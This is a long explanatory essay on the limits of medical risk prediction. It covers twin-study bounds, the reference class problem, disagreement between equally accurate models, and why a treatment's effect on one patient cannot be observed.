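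$$C=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{K}$$

The best model that sees only s gives each person their r. As with the error floor, what such a model explains is the variance of its predictions:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}[r^2]-K^2=KC-K^2=K(C-K)$$

The variance of the outcome itself is K(1 − K). Dividing one by the other gives the largest share of the variance in who falls ill that the model can explain:

$$\frac{K(C-K)}{K(1-K)}=\frac{C-K}{1-K}$$

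If 1% of people get a disease and an affected person's identical twin has a 40% chance of getting it, a model that uses only what the twins share can explain at most 0.39/0.99, or 39%, of the variance in who gets the disease, however many patients it is trained on.

Applying the formula to the counts in Roberts and colleagues gives these limits:

| | Pairs with both ill | Pairs with one ill | K | C | Most that shared factors can explain |
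|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 42 | 505 | 3.5% | 14% | 11% |
| Prostate cancer | 40 | 299 | 2.6% | 21% | 19% |
| Lung cancer | 18 | 296 | 1.1% | 11% | 10% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 29 | 113 | 2.0% | 34% | 33% |
| Parkinson's disease | 7 | 60 | 1.1% | 19% | 18% |
| Death from coronary heart disease, men | 153 | 451 | 23% | 40% | 23% |
| Thyroid autoimmunity | 7 | 17 | 5.5% | 45% | 42% |

Thyroid autoimmunity has the highest limit of the 24 diseases in the collection. Some of the counts are very small, and seven pairs in which both twins were ill are too few to estimate a percentage precisely.

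The calculation assumes that only shared factors link the twins' outcomes. If one twin infects the other, or a diagnosis in one leads doctors to examine the other more closely, C rises and the limit comes out too high, but it is still a valid upper limit. If women whose twin has breast cancer have preventive mastectomies, C falls and the limit comes out too low, so it is no longer a valid upper limit. The calculation also assumes that twins are like everyone else, and it covers only illness that had appeared by the end of the registries' follow-up.

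The limit also does not apply to anything that can differ between twins, such as smoking, an infection, a recent blood test or a scan. It does apply to every genetic test, because identical twins share a genome, apart from rare late mutations. A model that combines the genome with a person's later history could exceed the limit.

### Multiple sclerosis in Canada

In *Multiple sclerosis*, Goodin, Khankhanian and colleagues (2023) claim to show that the remaining luck in who develops multiple sclerosis (MS) is real. MS is a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves of the brain and spinal cord. The researchers used a Canadian register of 29,478 patients to find the risk to patients' twins and siblings, the ratio of women to men, and how that ratio had changed over the decades.

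Goodin and colleagues call people genetically susceptible if any environment could give them MS, and call an environment sufficient if it could cause the disease in a given susceptible person. Nobody can observe either directly, so they searched trillions of combinations of values for the unknown quantities and kept those that matched the Canadian figures. From these they derived two curves, one for susceptible men and one for susceptible women, showing how the chance of MS rises as sufficient environments become more common. The curve for men appears to level off below the curve for women, and so below 100%. Some susceptible men would then not develop MS even if all of them experienced a sufficient environment. Goodin and colleagues attribute this to a "truly" random factor and say that, if others replicate the finding, it would be evidence that the universe is not deterministic.

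The data cannot support such a broad conclusion. The plateaus in the curves are estimates from the fitted model, not rates observed in men known to have had a sufficient environment. An unrecorded but ordinary cause, such as the set of immune receptors a man happened to develop, would produce the same plateaus. The study is better evidence that genes and shared surroundings do not fully determine who gets MS than that nothing determines it.

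### Predicting illness from the genome

Roberts and colleagues asked how useful a complete genome would be to a healthy person if scientists understood every variant in it. They sorted genomes into up to 20 groups by genetic risk, then searched for mixtures of groups that reproduced the twin counts. From these, they picked the mixtures that would make a genome test most and least useful. For most diseases, they counted a test as positive if it put someone's total risk at 10% or more.

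In the best case, more than 90% of people would get a positive result for at least one of the 24 diseases. But for 23 of the diseases most people would test negative, and for 19 of them a negative result would still leave a person with at least 50% to 80% of the average risk.

Neil Risch, a statistical geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, objected that the study understated the potential of prediction. In UCSF's *Value of Genomics and Personalized Medicine Is Wrongly Downplayed*, he argues that identical twins alone cannot show how risk is spread across a population, and that a million genomes linked to medical records could greatly improve prediction.

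A disease with a lifetime risk (K) of 1% and an identical-twin concordance (C) of 40% shows that Risch is right about the spread of risk. In one version, 2.5% of people have a 40% risk and everyone else has none. In another, about 0.4% of people are certain to fall ill and everyone else has a risk of about 0.6%. Both versions fit the twin figures, and in both a perfect genetic model explains 39% of the variance. But the model's AUROC would be 0.99 in the first version and 0.70 in the second. A test could find every future patient in the first version, but only about 40% of them in the second.

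Roberts and colleagues allowed for many possible spreads of risk, which answers part of the objection. But they assumed that everyone has the same non-genetic risk, calculated by multiplying the average risk by one minus the heritability (the share of variation in a trait that genetic differences account for). If the heritability of breast cancer is 27%, nobody's risk can fall below 73% of the average, so the assumption guarantees that a negative test will be uninformative. Goodin and colleagues' model of MS, in which at least 48% of people have no chance of the disease, would make some negative results completely reassuring. Dreyfuss, Levner and colleagues (2012), in *How accurate can genetic predictions be?*, avoid the problem by deriving limits from heritability and prevalence without assuming any particular spread of risk.

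In *The mathematical limits of genetic prediction for complex chronic disease*, Keyes, Davey Smith and colleagues (2015) simulated a million populations of 10,000 people. They varied how common a gene variant was, how common an environmental factor that activates it was, and how often people fell ill for other reasons. How strongly the variant predicted disease depended almost entirely on how common the environmental factor was and how often people fell ill for other reasons. For example, suppose every carrier who smokes gets a disease that otherwise affects 1% of people. Carriers have a risk of about 80% in a population where 80% of people smoke, but only about 6% where 5% smoke.

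Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes such interactions, and that the effects of genes seem mostly to add up in traits like body mass index. A model that recorded both smoking and the variant would predict this disease very well, so their result is not an argument for chance either. But it shows that a limit calculated from twins is specific to one population at one time.

Actual scores fall well short of these limits. *Predicting Multiple Sclerosis* (Hone, Giovannoni and colleagues, 2022) describes a score that adds up the effects of 232 variants and was tested on about 488,000 British people. With age, sex and similar facts included, it had an AUROC of 0.71. Only 1.2% of the people in the top tenth of scores had MS, compared with 0.2% in the bottom tenth. Hone and colleagues doubt that such scores will ever help an individual, but the scores could help researchers choose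 participants for a prevention trial, because even a modestly higher rate of future cases reduces the number of people needed.

Common variants account for about 19% of susceptibility to MS, and the variants researchers had identified by 2022 explained about half of that. Bigger databases can close this gap, but a score based on common variants can't explain more than the 19%. Scores are also built mostly from the data of European volunteers, and they work less well for people of other ancestries. Prediction can be very accurate, however, for diseases that depend on a single gene, as *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* notes.

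### Luck for one person, causes for a population

In 2015 a paper in *Science* linked the lifetime risk of a cancer to how many times the stem cells in its tissue divide, and newspapers reported that most cancer was bad luck. Davey Smith and colleagues replied that luck can't explain why lung cancer went from a rarity to a common disease within a century. Rates of major cancers vary from 2-fold to 400-fold between times and places, according to The Institute of Cancer Research's *What's luck got to do with it?*. Davey Smith and colleagues compared rates in an American registry with rates in places where each cancer is rare, and estimated that about 80% of cancers are avoidable in principle.

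A cause can be nearly useless for predicting whether one person will fall ill and still be the best one to remove. If half of a population smokes, and lung cancer kills 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, then 82% of the lung cancer deaths would not happen without smoking. But smoking would explain only 4% of the variance in who dies of lung cancer, because nine in ten smokers do not die of it. In real data, smoking explained less than 10% of the variance in lung cancer deaths between individual British civil servants, but over 90% of the change in the United States death rate over time.

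### Chance or a cause nobody measured

What this evidence attributes to chance may instead be the effect of causes that researchers failed to record. Twin studies are especially open to this objection. For 11 cancers in the Nordic registries, the non-shared environment accounted for between 58% and 82% of the variation. Geneticists calculate this share by subtracting the effects of genes and shared upbringing, so it includes measurement error and one twin's smoking as well as luck.

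Stomach cancer supports the objection that apparent chance may reflect undiscovered causes. A century ago it made up a fifth of recorded American cancers, and a doctor could reasonably have attributed any one case to bad luck. Researchers later found that much of it is caused by *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that doctors can now test for and treat. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman expected such discoveries to continue, and wrote in a 1986 textbook that as knowledge grows, each person's estimated risk will approach zero or one.

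Searches for the missing causes have mostly found little. When researchers directly measured how siblings' experiences differed, those differences typically explained only a few per cent of the variation in behaviour and schooling. For body mass index, the non-shared influences at ages 20, 48, 57 and 63 were largely unrelated to one another, as would be expected if they came from passing accidents rather than lasting habits.

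Davey Smith's main reply is that it makes no practical difference whether the events are random or merely impossible to record, because either way nobody will be able to put each person's risk close to zero or one. Even a study that took regular biopsies from the embryo onwards and monitored every action minute by minute "wouldn't be quite intensive enough". This is right for a doctor treating a patient today. It is less certain as a forecast, because nobody can list in advance which causes will remain impossible to record, and a test can find a tumour early without anyone knowing why it started.

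The distinction between chance and an unmeasured cause still matters to anyone deciding what to research. Peto compared asking why one smoker rather than his brother got cancer to asking why a particular child did not inherit red hair from two parents who each carried the gene for it. Once the rules of inheritance are understood, the question about red hair isn't worth a research grant, but the question about the smoker might be if the cause of his cancer is only unmeasured.

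Whether chance is objective also matters in ethics. *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism* describes a view on which a patient's chance of survival is itself a good that should be shared fairly, for example by giving vaccines first to those with the lowest chances. The paper points out that this view treats chances as objective features of the world, like temperature. If a patient's fate is already settled and the probability only measures a doctor's ignorance, it is much harder to say what good the patient has received.

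## What a probability means for one patient

When a doctor tells a woman that she has an 8% risk of dying within a year, the 8% comes from what happened to other people. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what it means for her. Some think it measures a real tendency in her body, some think it measures how confident her doctor should be that she will die within the year, and others think it describes only the other people. The dispute matters to patients because models that perform about equally well across a hospital can give the same woman very different numbers.

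### One patient in two groups

Suppose a 60-year-old marathon runner learns that she has heart failure. Her hospital has records of 200 people her age with heart failure, and 60 of them died within a year. It also has records of 200 marathon runners her age, and 2 of them died within a year. Among people her age in neither group, the rate is 5%. None of the recorded runners had heart failure, so the hospital has no record of anyone else in both groups. Her risk is 30% if her doctor counts her as a heart-failure patient and 1% if he or she counts her as a runner.

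The conceptual objection to perfect prediction rests on the reference class problem. A reference class is a group of similar people, and the observed frequency of an outcome in that group serves as one person's probability. The problem is that each person belongs to many such groups, and their frequencies can differ. The logician John Venn described it in 1866 with the example of an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Venn imagined that living there harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Most of us would give more weight to the man's tuberculosis than to his nationality. Venn agreed, but pointed out that neither statistic gives us a reason to do so. The reason comes from what we already know about health.

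A prediction model has the same difficulty. In the runner's hospital, heart failure multiplies the odds of dying (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by about 8, and running divides them by about 5. A logistic regression with one weight for each would give her a risk of about 8%. That assumes running protects a failing heart as much as a healthy one, and the hospital's records contain no evidence for or against this. If runners live longer only because people with weak hearts don't run marathons, her risk is probably closer to 30%. If hard exercise strains a failing heart, it could be higher still.

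Venn also saw why an insurance company could use either frequency. Each is correct for its group, so a company that charged every heart-failure patient for a 30% risk would break even across those patients, whatever the runner's own prospects. A company that charged every runner for a 1% risk would likewise break even across runners. The choice of group matters only to the runner, whose premium depends on it.

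### Narrowing the group to one person

Matching a patient to a more similar group leaves fewer people from whom to estimate the risk. Suppose a register covers a million people, 5% of whom die within a year, and each yes-or-no fact about the patient halves the number who match. After ten facts, about 980 people remain, and their death rate is accurate to within a percentage point or two. After 15 facts, about 30 remain, and even if their true rate is still 5%, there is about a one in five chance that none of them died. After 20 facts, only about one person remains, the patient, whose death rate will be either 0% or 100%, and nobody will know which until the year is over.

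In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) considers a man called Sam, who might die in the next 12 months. Suppose the death rate among people like Sam settled near 4% before the data ran out, and stayed there however many more facts we matched on. Dawid calls such a stable value the "deep" risk, and there would be a good case for calling it Sam's own risk. He sees no particular reason to expect the rate to settle, and evidence that it does would be hard to collect because the matching group eventually shrinks to Sam alone.

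### A tendency, a belief or neither

A probability for a single patient can be interpreted as a propensity, a real tendency of that person, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever swallows it. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, argues that evidence-based medicine assumes this interpretation. When doctors say that a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, "lowers your risk" of a heart attack, they mean that the drug changes something about the patient rather than what the doctors believe.

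Fuller raises several objections. A heart attack usually follows when a fatty plaque in an artery ruptures and a clot cuts off the blood supply, and it is far from obvious that this sequence involves any chance. If it doesn't, everyone's propensity is 0% or 100%, and nobody's matches a population rate of 3%. Even if patients do have intermediate propensities, the average may be a poor guide for most of them, because rates of heart attack and stroke range from under 1% to over 50% across common subgroups. Treating the average as everyone's own risk also turns healthy people into patients with a risk to manage, which can lead to anxiety and overtreatment.

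The objection about mechanisms is weaker for cancer. If nothing determines which lung cell suffers the second change, each of Peto's two brothers has a real tendency of about 10% to develop the disease. But a doctor could find this number only by counting the altered cells in their lungs, which is not how epidemiologists estimate risk. Fuller compares counting the cells to examining a die, and the epidemiologists' method to drawing from an urn. We can work out a die's tendencies from its faces and weight, but if we draw a ball from an urn without looking at it, we know only how many balls of each colour the urn held.

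Fuller therefore prefers to read a patient's probability as a credence, the degree of belief a rational person would have given the evidence. In a Mayo Clinic decision aid, 3 in 100 people in a low-risk population have a heart attack within ten years without a statin, and 2 in 100 have one with it. A doctor who knows only that a patient comes from this population should be 3% confident that the patient will have a heart attack in that time without the drug, and 2% confident with it. Comparing the two numbers helps the doctor and patient decide about the statin, even if neither number is a property of the patient's body. This reading works whether or not heart attacks involve chance.

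Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that treating probability as a degree of belief still leaves the problem of choosing which group's rate applies to a patient. Coherence alone allows almost any belief. Someone could be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they are only 1% sure that it won't. Beliefs that guide medicine must also fit the evidence, and the evidence about a patient who smokes, has diabetes and is an athlete comes from several groups with different rates. Devanesan cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued in 2007 that every interpretation of probability faces this problem. A theory of belief can avoid it only by letting people believe more or less what they like.

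Devanesan prefers to keep propensities and estimate them from causal models, which describe how the relevant factors work together. For the runner, that would mean finding out what exercise does to a failing heart. This is sensible advice, but it depends on answering a question that researchers may not have studied. When a patient takes two drugs that nobody has tested together, Devanesan concludes that there is no rational way to settle on a probability.

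Fuller better explains what the number means, but Devanesan is right that this explanation doesn't settle which number the doctor should use. Fuller nearly concedes this, writing that a doctor's credence, when set to a population rate, reflects a fact about the population "rather than reflecting facts particular to the person".

Other writers give up on individual risk. Some follow the physician Alvan Feinstein, who proposed relying on clinically important subgroups, so that a doctor would treat high blood pressure mainly because it is high, not because a formula puts the patient's risk above a threshold. This spares doctors from acting on an unreliable number. But "people with a systolic pressure above 160" is also a reference class, and doctors treat its members because of what happened to earlier patients in that class.

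### From groups to individuals, and from individuals to groups

All of these positions rely on what Dawid calls reasoning from group to individual, which he finds never quite works, even in simple cases. Suppose a student, Karl, is about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he has failed, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. Even his failure rate over endless attempts at the same exam may not be a fixed fact about him. If each failure lowers his confidence and makes the next one more likely, his long-run rate depends partly on how his first few attempts go. Something similar could happen to a patient if each heart attack damages the heart and makes another more likely.

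Dawid then works in the opposite direction, from individual to group. A forecaster may give each person any probability, and we then check the forecasts against what happens. A weather forecaster who says 50% every day in a place where it rains on every odd day and no even day is calibrated overall, but the 50% is wrong for the subset of odd days. A forecaster who uses past weather should also be right on average about, say, Tuesdays that follow two wet days. The strictest test covers every subset that anyone could pick out using the information available to the forecaster.

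If two forecasters with the same information both pass this test, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases grows. This result is surprisingly strong because it does not depend on each day having a true probability of rain. It is also compatible with determinism. Someone who knew more could forecast better, but their forecasts would still average 40% across the days that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 40%.

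But the result holds only in the limit, so a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of people, Sam included, and still pass. The result also depends on the information used, so a new blood test would change everyone's numbers. And no method can guarantee forecasts that pass the test however the future turns out. Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks against which to judge a forecast, but thinks abandoning the term would be too extreme, provided people explain what they mean by it.

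*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because we can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of people we care about. This is good advice for a hospital, but it does not help the runner, because a model could be well calibrated for both heart-failure patients and runners whether it gave her 8% or 90%. Switching between the two estimates would change the average prediction in either group by less than half a percentage point.

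### 59,400 models for 100 women

Barreñada and colleagues used the Leuven ovarian tumour data to measure how much the choice of model matters in practice. They varied three choices that competent teams might make differently. They used 33 ways of building the model, including different kinds of regression and two methods based on decision trees, and six ways of handling the data, such as measuring tumours by diameter or by volume. The training patients came from Leuven, Malmö or Rome. The researchers trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, and each of the resulting 59,400 models estimated the risk of cancer for the same 100 women.

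They measured the spread of each woman's estimates, again without the most extreme 5%, and counted how many models put her on the other side of the 10% decision threshold from the majority. These are the averages when each model had 10,000 (synthetic) training patients:

| What varied | Spread of one woman's estimates | Models that disagreed with the majority decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 0.04 | 1% |
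| Data handling | 0.09 | 4% |
| Hospital | 0.11 | 8% |
| Way of building the model | 0.18 | 5% |
| Everything | 0.39 | 11% |

The rows for sample, data handling and hospital are for logistic regression. The usual confidence interval around a risk reflects only the training sample, so it would show about a tenth of the full spread. For one woman, the estimates covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. With only 400 training patients, the full spread was not much wider, at 0.46, and 12% of models differed from the majority. The average AUROC, the usual measure of a model's quality, stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 and so did not reflect the spread in individual estimates.

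The hospital row is another form of the reference class problem. In the original data, 23% of the tumours in Malmö were malignant, 37% in Leuven and 51% in Rome. A woman's estimate therefore depends on which city's patients she is compared with. For roughly a quarter of the women, one of the three hospitals' models led to a different decision from the other two.

The figure of 0.39 probably overstates how much equally good models disagree. Although the average AUROC was high, individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some were useless for deciding which patients to refer. The 33 ways of building a model included splitting a measurement such as age into "high" and "low" at the median, which Barreñada and colleagues themselves list as a discouraged practice. One method of filling in missing blood results used the patient's diagnosis, which a doctor would not yet have. With regression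 methods alone, the spread due to how the model was built was 0.11 instead of 0.18.

Barreñada and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the full uncertainty, because all their models used the same six measurements. Choosing different measurements would change the reference class most directly.

They still defend using such models. Like Venn's insurer, a hospital can benefit from a rule that works well on average, even if an equally useful rule would have treated some patients differently. But they oppose presenting a model's output as a personal fact about the woman in the consulting room.

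Computer scientists call this disagreement between similarly accurate models predictive multiplicity. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that models can disagree even when they learn from the same patients, because some training methods involve random steps. How much disagreement researchers find also depends on how many models they compare. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) and a logistic regression differed notably in 5.7% of patient subgroups. With five models, at least one pair differed notably in 42.4% of subgroups, though not all five met the study's standard for being about equally good. The subgroups that looked most vulnerable to disagreement mostly changed from one part of the data to another.

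Two equally accurate models might disagree about whether to approve a loan, and an applicant refused by one could fairly ask why that model should decide. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" to describe this problem. A woman could ask the same question if one model referred her for cancer surgery and an equally accurate one did not.

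### Using a disagreement to correct the models

In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein partly address the worry that two models can give the same patient different probabilities. If the models disagree about many patients, those patients' outcomes can be used to correct them, so well-tested models can differ on only a few.

Suppose models A and B each estimate the probability of death within a year for 10,000 patients whose outcomes are known but were not used in training. Their estimates differ by more than 5 percentage points for 1,000 of these patients.

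1. Separate these 1,000 patients into those to whom A gives the higher probability and those to whom B does. Say A is higher for 600 of them, with an average of 30% against B's 10%.
2. Count how many of the 600 died. Say 144 did, or 24%. A's average is 6 points too high and B's is 14 points too low.
3. Correct the worse model by adding 14 points to B's probability for each of the 600.
4. Compare the models again and repeat until they differ by more than 5 points on only a few patients.

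The averages in the first step are 20 points apart, so at least one model would have been wrong by 10 points or more whatever the death rate had been. We can measure the error without knowing any patient's true probability, because we can count the deaths in a group of 600. Chance would rarely move the death rate by more than three or four points, so it cannot explain an error of 14 points.

Each correction also makes the corrected model more accurate. Let d be the average of Y − p in the group, where Y is again the outcome and p the model's probability. Adding d to every p in the group changes the average squared error there to

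$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-p-d)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(Y-p)^2]-2d\,\mathbb{E}[Y-p]+d^2=\mathbb{E}[(Y-p)^2]-d^2$$

For B, d is 0.14, so the correction lowers the squared error by 0.0196 among the 600 and by about 0.0012 on average over all 10,000. That is small, but squared error can't go below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. They stop only when the two models agree closely on nearly everyone.

The procedure runs as long as the models differ by more than a tolerance ε, here 0.05, on at least a share ε of patients. One of the two groups then contains at least a share ε/2 of all patients, and one of the models is wrong there by more than ε/2 on average. Each correction therefore lowers that model's squared error by at least ε³/8. If both models start with a squared error of 0.1, there can be at most 12,800 corrections, which a computer can make quickly.

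Patients are the scarcer resource. The inventors roughly estimate, leaving out constant factors, that bringing two such models within 5 points of each other on 95% of people takes up to about 34,000 patients with known outcomes. That is a modest number for a national register, but the Leuven dataset gained about 70 women a year and would take nearly five centuries to reach it. The estimate is for the worst case, and real models may need far fewer patients, but the 100 test patients in Barreñada and colleagues' study were too few to settle much.

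Much of the disagreement between the ovarian cancer models can therefore be resolved. If a model trained in Rome overestimated risk for patients in Leuven, comparing its predictions with the outcomes of enough new Leuven patients would show the error, and correcting it would bring the predictions closer to what happens there. The procedure doesn't determine which hospital's patients to use, but a hospital that wants a model for its own patients should clearly use data from those patients.

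Two models can give close estimates and still lead to different decisions. With a threshold of 10%, estimates of 8% and 12% are within 5 points of each other but lead to different advice. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Du and colleagues extended the method in 2024 so that the two models also agree on the best action for each person.

### What agreement leaves open for the runner

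Two models can also agree and both be uninformative. If each gives every patient a 20% risk, the procedure has no disagreement to use. Finding what the models missed would require a better model or tests on further groups, such as smokers or people over 80. Researchers can correct a model on many such groups in the same way, and each correction improves it, but every group must be large enough to estimate its death rate reliably.

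The runner is not in any such group. Under the guarantee in the example, two models may still differ by any amount on up to 5% of patients, and people with unusual combinations of traits are the most likely to be among them. One model could give her a probability of 8% and the other 30%. Both could pass every test the hospital has enough patients to run, and her outcome won't show which estimate is right either.

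Her doctor can ask for a different measurement, such as a scan showing how well her heart pumps. That might place her in a group the hospital knows well, where her risk doesn't depend much on whether she runs. The doctor can also deliberately ignore some information, as Dawid recommends when detailed information makes good forecasts hard to achieve. A forecast based on a few common facts is less tailored to her, but the hospital can check it against hundreds of earlier patients.

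The uncertainty about her probability is irreducible in practice for now because there are too few people like her to estimate it better. A register of runners with heart failure from many countries could reduce that uncertainty, whether or not her death or survival is already determined.

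## Treatment effects that cannot be observed in one patient

If the runner with heart failure is still alive in a year, it will be clear whether a forecast of her death came true, but not whether her drug helped. She might have lived without it, and she can't repeat the year without the drug to find out. Unlike the accuracy of a prognosis, a treatment's effect on one patient can therefore remain uncertain even after the outcome is known.

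Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a patient would have with a treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. If recovery counts as 1 and failure as 0, the effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if the treatment turns a failure into a recovery, −1 if it prevents a recovery, and 0 if it makes no difference. Doctors see Y(1) or Y(0) but never both. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, stress that this is as true after treatment as before it. A model can learn to predict deaths from thousands of recorded deaths, but it has no recorded treatment effects for individual patients to learn from.

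Because a treatment's effect cannot be observed in one patient, medicine compares groups and uses a group's frequency as each member's probability. *The Risk GP Model* (Fuller and Flores, 2015) gives the example of women with one set of risk factors. About 25% of them have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years, compared with about 20% if they take a statin. A doctor can truthfully tell such a woman that the drug lowers her risk from 25% to 20%, but the figures would be the same whether the statin gave every woman a little protection or fully protected a few and did nothing for the rest.

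### What a trial leaves open

Suppose that 60% of patients recover in the treated half of a large randomised trial and 40% in the untreated half. Let b be the share of patients who would recover only with the treatment, h the share who would recover only without it, and a the share who would recover either way. Then

$$a+b=0.6,\qquad a+h=0.4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b-h=0.2$$

The trial fixes the difference between b and h but neither number separately. Since h can't be negative, b is at least 20%. Since a can't be negative, b is at most 60%. Anything in between fits the results equally well, as these three possible groups of 100 patients show:

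| | Least benefit | Outcomes unrelated | Most benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Recover only with treatment | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| Recover only without treatment | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| Recover neither way | 40 | 24 | 0 |

In each column 60 patients recover with treatment and 40 without. A larger trial of the same design would measure the 60% and the 40% more precisely, but b could still be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that no amount of data of this kind can narrow this range. Randomisation gives no information about how a person's outcome with treatment is related to their outcome without it, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains.

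The top end of the range is harder to believe than the bottom. It would require the treatment to reverse every patient's outcome, while the bottom end requires only that the treatment never prevents a recovery.

The range is also much narrower when nearly everyone has the same outcome. If a share p of patients recovers with treatment and a share q without it, the share b who recover only if treated lies between p − q (or zero, if p − q is negative) and the smaller of p and 1 − q. In a trial of two ulcer drugs, 96% of patients healed on one and 92% on the other, so between 4% and 8% of patients would have healed on the first drug but not on the second.

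### Measurements and assumptions that narrow the range

Knowing more about the patients helps, sometimes a great deal. Here are two ways of splitting the patients in the 60% and 40% trial into equal halves:

| | Recover with treatment | Recover without | Recover only because of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 90% | 70% | 20% to 30% |
| Severe illness | 30% | 10% | 20% to 30% |
| Carriers of a gene variant | 90% | 20% | 70% to 80% |
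| Non-carriers | 30% | 60% | 0% to 30% |

Splitting patients by severity narrows the possible share helped by the drug from 20–60% to 20–30%, and lowers the largest possible share harmed from 40% to 10%. Severity is no guide to who should get the drug, because the drug adds 20 points to the recovery rate in both halves. But severity narrows the range because it predicts recovery. If 90% of mild patients recover with treatment and 70% without, the drug can help at most the 30% who would not recover without it, and harm at most the 10% who do not recover with it.

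The gene variant narrows the overall range less, to 35–55%, but it is far more useful. Non-carriers do worse with the drug, so it must harm at least 15% of all patients. Doctors who treated only carriers would raise the recovery rate from 60% to 75%.

Kallus shows that the share of patients who benefit from a treatment can be determined if and only if, in every group of patients with the same records, the outcome is certain with the treatment, without it, or both. Type 1 diabetes met this condition because patients reliably died before insulin, so everyone who has survived on insulin owes their life to it. Such cases are rare. As long as a patient's records leave both outcomes in doubt, the uncertainty about the share who benefit is irreducible given those measurements.

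Researchers can close the gap with an assumption instead. If the drug never prevents a recovery, h is zero and exactly 20% benefit. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) lists "no harm" among the possible restrictions, and states that any assumption strong enough to determine the exact number is untestable. How a treatment works can make this assumption reasonable, for example when it supplies a vitamin the patient lacks. It is a poor assumption for major surgery, which kills some people who would otherwise have lived. Data can refute it, as the non-carriers' results would here, but cannot confirm it.

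### Whether the missing outcome should affect the decision

Scott Mueller and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argue that doctors should ideally treat only the people a treatment would rescue. Since nobody can identify those people, they judge a treatment by its probabilities of benefit and harm. To narrow the possible ranges of these probabilities, they combine trial data with records of patients who chose their own treatment, because that choice may reveal something about a patient's health.

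Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". In their example, 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% recover without it. The probability of benefit lies between 28% and 49%, and the probability of harm between 0% and 21%. In their view, the doctor needs only the two recovery rates. Treating everyone produces the most recoveries of any rule that uses the same information.

The dispute is about whether harming a patient is worse than failing to help one. Someone who counts each harmed patient three times would reject the drug if the harm were at its maximum, because three times the 21 harmed is more than the 49 helped. Rejecting it would reduce recoveries from 49 in 100 to 21. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that, in general, more people die under a policy that gives weight to these unseen harms. It also questions the claim by the policy's supporters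 that medical ethics favours it.

Mueller and Pearl gave an example in which only their method appeared to detect a harmful treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that they used records of patients' own choices in their analysis but left them out of the ordinary one. When both analyses use these records, the ordinary one also detects the harm, and the rejoinder proves that under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions the two will always agree about harm.

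For a doctor choosing a treatment today, Dawid and Senn make the stronger argument, but the share of patients harmed still matters to researchers. Kallus points out that a change with no average effect may help half of the people and harm the other half, which would be well worth investigating.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that the missing outcome exists. If the laws of nature and the state of the world fix everything in advance, "She would have recovered without the drug" is either true or false, and uncertainty about one patient's treatment effect is irreducible only in practice. If chance inside the body plays a part in recovery, there may be no fact about what would have happened, in which case the uncertainty would be irreducible in principle.

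### Treating the same patient again

Nobody can observe the same headache both with and without a drug, but someone who gets many headaches can treat some with the drug and others with a placebo. In a trial with one participant, often called an N-of-1 trial, the patient receives both in random order over several cycles and serves as their own control. Researchers have run such trials with fentanyl for cancer pain and temazepam for insomnia.

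Testing a headache drug repeatedly in one patient gives its average effect on that patient, but each headache still has only one outcome. *Causal Inference in the Age of Decision Medicine* notes that crossover designs assume that everything else relevant stays constant. In slides from 2016, the statistician Stephen Senn therefore limits them to stable chronic diseases. A patient who has had a stroke or a burst appendix can't return to their original condition for the second treatment.

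Even with a chronic disease, one patient may not have enough episodes to measure a treatment's effect. Suppose a woman's migraines clear within two hours 60% of the time with a drug and 40% of the time with a placebo. If she treats ten attacks with each, the placebo will do at least as well as the drug about one time in four. If she treats 50 with each, the chance of that falls below 3%, but at one migraine a week the trial would last almost two years. Recording how much the pain fell, rather than whether it cleared, would shorten the trial because each attack would supply more information.

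### Whether "responder" names a lasting trait

Trials often label each participant a responder or a non-responder, terms Senn has long criticized. *Response quality and variation* (Senn, 2017) discusses paracetamol for tension headache, where 59% of people were pain-free after two hours with the drug and 49% with a placebo. Because researchers studied each person only once, the share who benefited could be anywhere from 10% to 51%, though people commonly conclude that it was 10%.

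Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, explains why treating one headache per person cannot show whether a drug works only for some people. If paracetamol relieves about 60% of headaches, it might work for everyone 60% of the time, or for 60% of people every time. A trial that treats each person once gives the same result either way. Treating two headaches per person would distinguish the two possibilities. If response were a lasting trait, 60% of people would be pain-free both times and 40% neither time. If it were pure chance, 36% would be pain-free both times, 48% exactly once and 16% neither time. Searching for a gene that explains response makes sense only if the results resemble the first pattern.

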